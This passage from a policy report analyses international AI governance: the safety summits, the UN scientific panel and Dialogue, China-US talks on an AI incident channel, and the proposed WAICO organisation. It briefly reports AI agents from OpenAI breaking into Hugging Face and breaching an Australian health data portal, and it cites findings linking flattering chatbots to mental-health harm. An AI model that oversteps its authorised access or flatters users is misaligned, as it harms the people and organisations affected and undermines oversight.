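China has never been a member. It had no comparable institute in May 2024, but neither did Germany or Italy, which still agreed to the founding statement, so this cannot fully explain China's absence. The members were the United States, its allies and close partners, and some of the tests concern national security. Since 2025, foreign institutes have been able to talk to the China AI Safety and Development Association, but it has no public mandate to test models for the Chinese government.

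The members can still test China's open-weight models despite its absence, and the British institute has already tested Kimi K3. But Chinese evaluators do not help design the methods, and the members cannot compare their results with pre-release tests done inside Chinese laboratories. A Chinese regulator also has less reason to accept a foreign finding if its own experts had no say in how the test worked. The Shanghai texts' proposals for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments will be hard to carry out while the two sides develop their tests separately.

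### Weak promises and lasting institutions

Critics mainly object that the summits rely on unenforceable promises and that companies have kept them poorly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from before the Seoul summit that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute access to unreleased models, as they had agreed to do at Bletchley. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called compliance with the Seoul commitments "patchy" around the world.

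*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54%.

The Future of Life Institute's findings from July 2026 are more damaging. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a red line. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did, an exception that the Seoul commitment to stop did not include. Because the leading companies' frameworks now promise less, Chinese companies that never published one are less far behind than a count of frameworks suggests.

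Defenders of the summits can point out that before November 2023 no government had an institute for testing frontier models, governments had no shared scientific report on the risks, and few developers had explained in public when they would consider a model too dangerous to release. Governments have also begun to build on the company frameworks in legislation. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, which suggests that voluntary commitments can help lead to binding rules. So far this has had less visible effect on Chinese developers. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had taken no public position on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by mid-2026.

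The defence is convincing for the report and the institutes, which have continued through changes of government and a change of agenda. It is much weaker for the company promises, because the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the critics.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The shared risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul would be an obvious agenda item, since neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit produced them. China was not part of that plan and would first have to decide whether to join.

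## The United Nations dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote, while the hosts of the AI summits choose whom to invite. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss it. Neither body can make rules, inspect a model or give orders to a company. China has supported both. The United States sent only a working-level official to the first Dialogue and opposes any step from discussion towards global rules.

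### The two bodies and their limits

A 39-member advisory group set up by the UN in 2023 made seven recommendations on AI in September 2024, according to the Russian technology site CNews. That month, UN members decided in the Global Digital Compact to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out the details. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, so governments did not have to take sides.

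The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. One of its two chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and does not test models itself. Each year it must produce one report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it should help governments decide without telling them what to do. It can also publish shorter briefs on single themes.

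The secretary-general proposes the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Governments may nominate candidates, who must disclose any conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. This limits China and the United States to two seats each, although their companies build most of the strongest models. The cap suits China's argument that a few countries should not decide for the rest.

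The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe AI, capacity-building, human rights, human oversight and open models. Two chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 the chairs must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which is the only step in the resolution that resembles a negotiation.

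The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI and gives them no budget of their own. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at the session that begins in September 2027.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. China's emphasis on capacity-building therefore matches what governments in general told the UN they wanted.

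China's speaker was Jia Guide, its ambassador to the UN in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), he called the UN the "main channel" and asked for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. In the 2023 Initiative, sovereignty had mainly meant that foreign suppliers must obey local law. Jia's definition puts no duty on suppliers and supports any government that wants to buy Chinese technology despite American objections.

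The American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She stressed AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The European Union's speaker asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

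Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) says the Dialogue "called for" such a system. The resolution provides only for a summary by the chairs, though Xinhua's wording suggests that governments adopted a text. At a private discussion that Brookings held two weeks later, some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract.

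At a separate UN event in Geneva that week, the Chinese state research body CAICT made a more practical proposal, inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. China is outside the network of government safety institutes, so the proposal could give its evaluators another way to work with foreign evaluators, if any accept.

### The panel's first report

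The panel published a preliminary report about a week before the Dialogue. Its members wrote the report in three months under Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Besides safety, the preliminary report covers topics such as AI's effects on the economy, human rights, culture and children.

Tanner and colleagues summarise its main findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. These figures support China's complaint that a few countries hold the key resources, but China is itself one of those countries. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that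 flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

The panel warned that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Its yearly schedule adds to this problem, because at the rate it found, the capability of agents would double roughly two or three times between reports. The chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. China and the United States can therefore both accept the findings without changing what they do.

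### The 2024 resolution on capacity-building

China's main success at the UN came on 1 July 2024, before either the dialogue or the scientific panel existed, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution, "Enhancing International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced it (CGTN's *Ambassador Fu Cong introduces China-proposed AI resolution at UNGA* (2024)), and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages countries to help poorer ones gain the skills and technology to use AI, and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. China can cite the call for a non-discriminatory environment against export controls, though the resolution does not mention them and is not binding.

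The United States had led a similar effort a few months earlier, the resolution of 21 March 2024 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The two texts overlap a good deal. Both leave out military AI and call for developing countries to benefit from the technology. The American text has more on safeguards and less on practical help than the Chinese one. Each government supported the other's text, which seems less likely to happen in 2026.

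To follow up its resolution, China promotes a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, an informal circle of UN members. By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives from member states, according to ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026). Fu said the participants had been able to "witness firsthand the dynamic momentum of AI development", which suggests the events were partly a showcase. He gave no evidence of what anyone had learned or later built. It is also unclear from his count of three workshops whether China met its earlier target of ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025.

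### China in the Security Council

The Security Council can discuss the military uses of AI that the panel and the Dialogue must avoid. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025, and France did so in September 2026.

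China's statements at these meetings have combined warnings about AI with complaints about American policy. In 2023, China said AI should not become a "runaway horse" (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). In December 2024, Fu opposed discriminatory barriers and said AI was not a cake for a small group of people (Zhang, *China's envoy*, 2024). At the 2025 meeting, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025).

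On 23 September 2026, the Security Council heard from Bengio and the heads of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* had reported, citing Reuters, that the two Chinese developers were also expected to speak, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting names only the other four as invited speakers. Delangue told the council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents in July because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

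According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for international standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to check what frontier models can do.

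Fu's reply was more general. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. CNews adds that he wanted a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible. None of the press accounts mentions him taking up Bengio's reporting system or Amodei's ban, either of which would have made his appeal more specific. He did say that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public".

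He directed his sharpest words at the United States, without naming it. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking a monopoly and rejected "us-versus-them" groups in technology. He argued that such groups endanger everyone's security by producing incompatible standards.

Fu also discussed military AI, which the Shanghai texts leave out. *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, reports that he urged states to avoid an arms race and strategic miscalculation, opposed deliberate attacks on civilians with AI weapons, and said humans must always make the final decision. His statement on human control of weapons is clearer than anything China has published at its own conference.

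Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected the idea of global AI governance. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and that states should instead share good practice and build their own capacity. His view leaves some common ground with China on capacity-building but hardly any on institutions. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, which is closer to the American position than to support for a strong global system.

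### Whether China puts the UN at the centre

Chinese officials and texts do not always describe the UN's role in the same way.

| Date | Speaker or text | The UN's role |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | "Main channel" |
| May 2026 | Fu Cong, in New York | "Central role" |
| 6 July 2026 | Jia Guide, in Geneva | "Main channel" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi Jinping, in Shanghai | "Important role" |
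| July 2026 | Chair's statement of WAIC | "Central role" in global governance |
| 15 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | "Main channel" |

Xi's phrase is the weakest, and he used it the day after 29 states signed the agreement on WAICO. Calling the UN "important" leaves room for a second important organisation, which calling it "central" does not obviously do. However, Xi's wording differs less from the chair's statement than it appears to, because the statement's English text in Jiemian applies "central role" to global governance as a whole and calls only for the panel and the Dialogue to play their "due roles" in AI. The Foreign Ministry also returned to "main channel" two months after the speech, so Xi's wording probably did not mark a change of policy.

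China's conduct gives its claim some support. Ma welcomed the new bodies as "important platforms" when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025 (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). On 31 July 2026, China's mission in New York briefed representatives of more than 70 countries and organisations on that summer's WAIC, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. China also belongs to two groups that have endorsed the UN's role. BRICS leaders called the UN the core of global AI governance, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation supported its central coordinating role, according to Yao's Fudan report.

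China has given up little by supporting the UN bodies, because they cannot restrict Chinese companies or inspect their models. This support also gives China an advantage over the United States among developing countries, whose governments mostly want the UN to be involved. China has been less consistent about working through the UN to create a new organisation. In 2023 it supported discussing one there, but two years later it proposed WAICO under a separate treaty.

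The best case for WAICO is that the UN bodies can discuss and assess AI but have no money to train officials or build computing centres. A separate organisation could do that work, and the UN could coordinate it with the work of others. One speaker at the Brookings discussion saw coordination as the UN's most plausible role in AI and compared it to conducting an orchestra. Secretary-General Guterres's support for WAICO suggests he sees no conflict, and the chair's statement commits WAICO to staying in contact with other international organisations.

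The case against WAICO is that its agenda overlaps with the Dialogue's. The Dialogue's agenda includes capacity-building, open models and compatibility between national rules, and WAICO's reported functions involve much the same topics. The BRICS leaders had opposed this kind of duplication in their declaration supporting the UN. The commitment to stay in contact with the UN is also weak, because WAICO would not have to report to it or follow its recommendations.

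Participants at Brookings worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, would together encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, but some participants dismissed it as mostly for show and wrongly said it had few African members.

The 2027 consultations on "common understandings" will be an early test of whether WAICO weakens the UN, since WAICO members could arrive with a joint position that other states had no part in writing. Funding will be another test, because Resolution 79/325 invites governments to fund the panel and the Dialogue and requires them to publish their contributions. Anyone will be able to compare what China gives the UN bodies with whatever it discloses about its spending on WAICO.

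## Direct talks between China and the United States

Senior Chinese and American officials held private talks on AI in the United States in the same week that their countries' representatives clashed over it in the Security Council. The two presidents then agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. This revived contacts that had lapsed after a single formal meeting in 2024. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have said publicly who would operate the channel or which incidents it would cover.

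### Geneva, Lima and the break

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised China's misuse of AI. The Foreign Ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither side announced a second meeting.

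The most definite result came six months later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed at the APEC summit in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so only China's was new. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, but they did not define human control or provide for any checks.

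The AI talks went no further under Biden, who left office in January 2025. Relations were already fragile, and in July 2024 China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that the Trump administration rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. Trump and Xi reached a one-year deal in late 2025 that eased some trade and technology controls, but the AI talks did not resume until 2026.

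Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put AI back on the agenda. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, shortly before the visit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo alleging that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. However, the summit's new Board of Trade was for easier subjects, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observes that it seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

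### The September 2026 agreement

China and the United States resumed talks on AI through their trade negotiators. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, held a first session on AI during the round of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have direct access to their presidents, which the officials in Geneva mostly lacked. But neither runs a department that evaluates AI models, and the arrangement ties the AI talks to the state of the trade relationship.

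The two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's three-day visit to Washington. Their accounts match in substance and differ mainly in the name used for the results.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | The two leaders agreed to use it instead of "AI" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
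| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Next session | By November | In November |

AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. Trump uses it for AI in general because, as he told reporters, "artificial" suggests the technology is fake. The American name therefore isn't evidence that the two governments agreed to discuss machines that surpass humans. It is also doubtful that Xi adopted the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked it.

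The presidents' remarks differed more than the two texts did. At the White House, Xi said their countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share technology with China, because America was at least a year ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes analysts who still valued the summit for creating working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

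### What the incident channel is for

The channel is meant to let each government warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its AI models. Events this summer showed why this might be useful. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that one had breached a government health data portal. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, officials in Beijing could have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked on purpose.

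A message calling an incident an accident might not be enough, since a government that had attacked deliberately could send the same message. The receiving side would want evidence, such as records of what the agent did and proof that the developer had stopped it. That evidence could reveal how a company builds its models or how a government investigates intrusions. Paul Triolo, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, therefore expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

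Triolo also says that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Choosing those institutions will be difficult, because neither country has given one agency a clear mandate over frontier AI risks.

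The threshold for sending a warning is also unsettled. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sets a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack shutting down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and says that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents. A higher threshold would avoid many warnings about minor intrusions, but could delay the first message until the damage had been done.

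EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that official statements did not specify who would staff either end or what should happen after an alert.

The two militaries are negotiating separately. After the September summit, China announced a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces, which would matter if an AI system caused an incident at sea or in a military network. Defence officials discussed crisis communication for two days in Washington in early November. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports slow progress on the memorandum and differing views within the American administration.

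### Shenzhen and the next exchange

Before flying to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

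Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the American broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes Xinhua's account, which mentions human control but no military commitment.

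Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it has weaker support because only one government has described it. It also leaves open whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz. If approving the operation once were enough, an AI system could still choose hundreds of targets without further human approval.

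The leaders' meeting was separate from the next session of the AI dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set this session for 27 November and that preparations were under way on the agenda and participants. Neither government seems to have published an account of a meeting on that date by early December, so it is uncertain whether the session took place. The two sides may have met quietly, but China's Commerce Ministry had publicised the September session a day after that round of talks ended.

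### Chips, copying and global rules

Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules address a gap in the earlier export controls, because many Chinese laboratories rent the chips they cannot import. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Hong Kong news site HK01 reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States on 1 December of using such rules to suppress China's AI development.

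Washington sees its chip controls as a safety measure. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, United Daily News reports, citing Reuters. Chinese officials can hardly accept that argument, since it makes safety depend on China staying behind. If Washington insists on it, the two sides can still discuss accidents and testing, but not their computing capacity, which largely determines how fast their models can advance.

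The release of Kimi K3 revived accusations that Chinese developers copy American models. These accusations make even talks about testing harder. An American laboratory that fears imitation has reason to withhold details of its safety tests, because those details can reveal what a model can do. Export controls proposed by the Chinese government may soon require Chinese companies to be just as guarded with foreigners.

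The two governments also disagree about whether an agreement between them should lead to global rules. At the APEC leaders' session, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, and days earlier it had said publicly that it hoped the United States would join WAICO. Any rule the two countries agree on might therefore stay bilateral, because Washington would resist making it global.

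### Beijing and the calls for a slowdown

Some people building frontier models wanted the talks to go further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. China's position matters to any such plan because American companies and officials will be reluctant to slow down if Chinese developers can use the time to catch up.

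China's leaders did not clearly accept or reject the idea in their public remarks at the September and November summits. Both times, Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control but did not say how fast it should advance. In the Security Council, China's ambassador had answered Amodei and Altman only with general demands for regulation. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, but Xi did not confirm this in his public remarks.

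China would have reason to be cautious about agreeing to a slowdown now, because it could preserve the American lead while the chip controls continued. China's policy also treats development and *anquan* (safety or security) as equal goals, and its government is counting on AI for economic growth. A slowdown by American companies alone would suit China much better, which is one reason Washington is unlikely to support one.

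Rules on what developers must do before releasing a model might be easier to negotiate than a common pace. Gilad Abiri proposed such rules as the next topic for the two governments in a Chinese-language opinion piece for Caixin on 24 November. Under them, each country could delay a dangerous model without promising to stay behind the other. Bessent's plan to compare pre-release testing methods is similar, but it would not oblige anyone to use them.

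### The case for talks between two states

Few governments could restrain frontier AI, because few have jurisdiction over the leading developers. The UN panel found that the United States and China hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and most of the strongest models come from their companies. A conference of 90 governments can agree that those companies should be careful, but only the US and Chinese governments could require most of them to report an accident or delay a release.

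Two governments can also discuss matters they would not raise in a large meeting, such as weaknesses in their power grids or the cyber abilities of unreleased models. They need to agree on only one definition of an incident. Ministers in Seoul planned shared risk thresholds that never appeared. China and the United States could start with a single threshold and revise it after the first false alarm.

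Arms control offers some support for starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1967 they presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most other countries later joined. But nuclear weapons were mainly under government control, while private companies develop frontier AI and some release their models for anyone to copy. An agreement between China and the United States would do little about a dangerous open-weight model that people elsewhere had already downloaded.

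Specialists expect modest results. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. But he thought dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

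### Who is left out, and what happens in a crisis

Bilateral talks exclude other countries that bear the same risks. The agent that breached Australia's health data portal came from an American company, but the planned channel connects only the United States and China. Countries that run Chinese models in their public services would also have no right to a warning about a flaw in those models. The two governments could promise to alert any state affected by an incident, but their September accounts include no such promise.

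This objection is particularly awkward for China. Its officials have argued since 2023 that AI should not be left to a few powerful countries, yet most of the world would have to accept whatever deal He and Bessent negotiated. China can reply that the talks cover risks between the two countries while the UN deals with general rules. That answer would be less convincing if the two governments agreed on standards for testing models and expected everyone else to follow them.

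Such talks are also likely to stop when relations deteriorate, which is when an incident channel would be most useful. More than two years passed between the meeting in Geneva and the next formal session. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries already had a line for such calls. Triolo thinks an AI channel could remain useful in tense periods. It would be more likely to do so if technical staff on both sides exchanged routine messages without needing political approval for each one.

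For now, the dialogue depends on politicians and trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the two men in charge of the AI talks will also be managing a tariff war between their countries.

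## Commitments and results compared

China and the United States could do more about frontier AI together than any other two governments, but their talks have so far produced less than some forums with far less power. The table compares the talks with four other forums.

| Forum | Participants | Force of the texts | Most specific safety commitment | Means of checking it | Most concrete result so far |
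|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC and WAICO | Delegates from 102 countries and organisations at WAIC 2026; 38 WAICO signatories | WAIC texts bind nobody; the WAICO treaty binds states that become parties | AI agents should have clear limits, traceable actions and alarms (2026) | None provided | A signed treaty, which at least two states have approved |
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; 89 countries and two organisations in 2026; 20 companies | Voluntary | Companies will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risk below their own threshold (2024) | Anyone can read the published frameworks; no outside body rules on compliance | Twelve company frameworks, a scientific report and a network of testing institutes |
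| United Nations process | 193 member states; 40 scientists and other experts on the panel | Advisory | None for developers; the panel must report every year | The reports are public | A preliminary report and one meeting of the Dialogue |
| China-US talks | Two governments | Political statements | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | None | An agreement to set up an incident channel, and one session of the new dialogue |
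| Scientists' dialogues | Chinese and Western scientists, some with ties to companies or governments | Personal statements | No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help (2024) | None of their own, though laboratories can test models for self-replication | A series of joint statements |

The most precise demands mostly come from people who cannot enforce them. The scientists set a clear limit on self-copying, but they can't stop a company from exceeding it. The companies that signed in Seoul could hold back a dangerous model, but they also decide what counts as too dangerous. The Chinese and American governments could impose rules on most of the leading developers, but the clearest commitment both have confirmed is about nuclear weapons.

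### Four grades of result

The results of these forums fall into four grades, from the easiest to achieve to the hardest:

1. A text: someone has issued a document, but nobody has signed it.
2. Signatures: named governments, companies or individuals have put their names to a document.
3. A working institution: a body with members or staff meets regularly and produces something.
4. A documented change: public evidence shows that developers or governments act differently, and connects this to the forum.

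In the China-US talks, the two governments have published matching accounts of the incident channel but signed nothing, and neither appears to have said who will run it. The scientists' dialogues have produced statements signed by named researchers, though only on their own behalf. WAIC and WAICO have also produced a signed treaty, with 38 states as signatories, but WAICO's council had not held its first meeting by early December. The UN process has a working institution, and its panel has published a report and its Dialogue has met.

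Only the summits have led to a documented change, which is that companies published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft issued theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The change is narrow because it affects only what companies publish. Several companies have since weakened the pledges in their frameworks.

Seven countries now run China's Mazu weather-warning system, and China could count this as a result. But China can supply Mazu without WAIC or WAICO, and the system has nothing to do with the safety of AI models.

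A forum's grade does not measure its importance. A reliable incident channel would rank only as a working institution, but it could stop two nuclear powers from mistaking an accident for an attack. The grades could also change within weeks. WAICO would move up if its council met and appointed staff who began work.

### How Guey and colleagues placed WAICO

In June 2026, a month before the treaty was signed, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro compared the proposed body with existing ones. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) used public documents to score fifteen laws, declarations and organisations under fixed headings.

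One score measures what an instrument emphasises. The researchers gave principles such as safety and development 0, 0.5 or 1 according to their weight in the text, and combined five of them in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a text wholly about rights and safety, to +3, for one wholly about the other three principles. The researchers also rated breadth of membership from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (open to every state). They scored formalisation from 0 to 5, giving a body one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table gives nine of the fifteen results.

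| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seoul Declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
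| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that only WAICO and China's own 2023 Initiative combined universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. They concluded that AI governance was acquiring a second "pole", and that WAICO would be the first permanent organisation built around it. They draw on the idea of competitive regime creation, in which states that dislike existing institutions build a new one to contest their terms.

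They also found that WAICO responds to a real gap. None of the eight Western and like-minded instruments scored high on closing the AI divide between rich and poor countries, and six scored zero. Six of the other seven instruments scored high.

The researchers considered three roles for WAICO: a competitor to Western groups, a complement to the UN, and a place where developing countries coordinate. They thought the last fitted best, and saw WAICO more as a caucus with a headquarters than as a rival set of rules.

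### Scoring WAICO again from the treaty

When it was proposed, WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but little else. The signed agreement adds most of the missing details. Russia's Foreign Ministry published the text, which Anna Sytnik describes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column for the newspaper Kommersant. Sytnik heads a Russian non-profit and sits on an expert council on BRICS.

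| Element | What the agreement provides | Point on paper | In place by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charter | The agreement itself | 1 | Yes |
| Secretariat | A permanent secretariat alongside a council | 1 | No sign of one at work |
| Budget | Yearly contributions, voluntary donations and income from joint projects | 1 | No sign of an adopted budget |
| Voting rules | One vote per member; consensus, or failing that a two-thirds majority | 1 | Yes, though untried |
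| Defined membership | Open to all states; 38 have signed | 1 | Partly, as most have yet to finish national approval |

WAICO scores 5 out of 5 if a provision in the treaty is enough, but 3 if a secretariat and a budget must already exist. The lower score is fairer, since Guey and colleagues say they wanted to measure how much machinery is "in place". Even a 3 is generous, because it puts WAICO level with the UN Dialogue and panel, which have already met and published.

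The voting rule gives smaller members more protection than the earlier official summaries suggested. If all 38 signatories join and vote, a two-thirds majority will require 26 votes. China could then be outvoted, and the thirteen African signatories could block a decision if they all voted against it.

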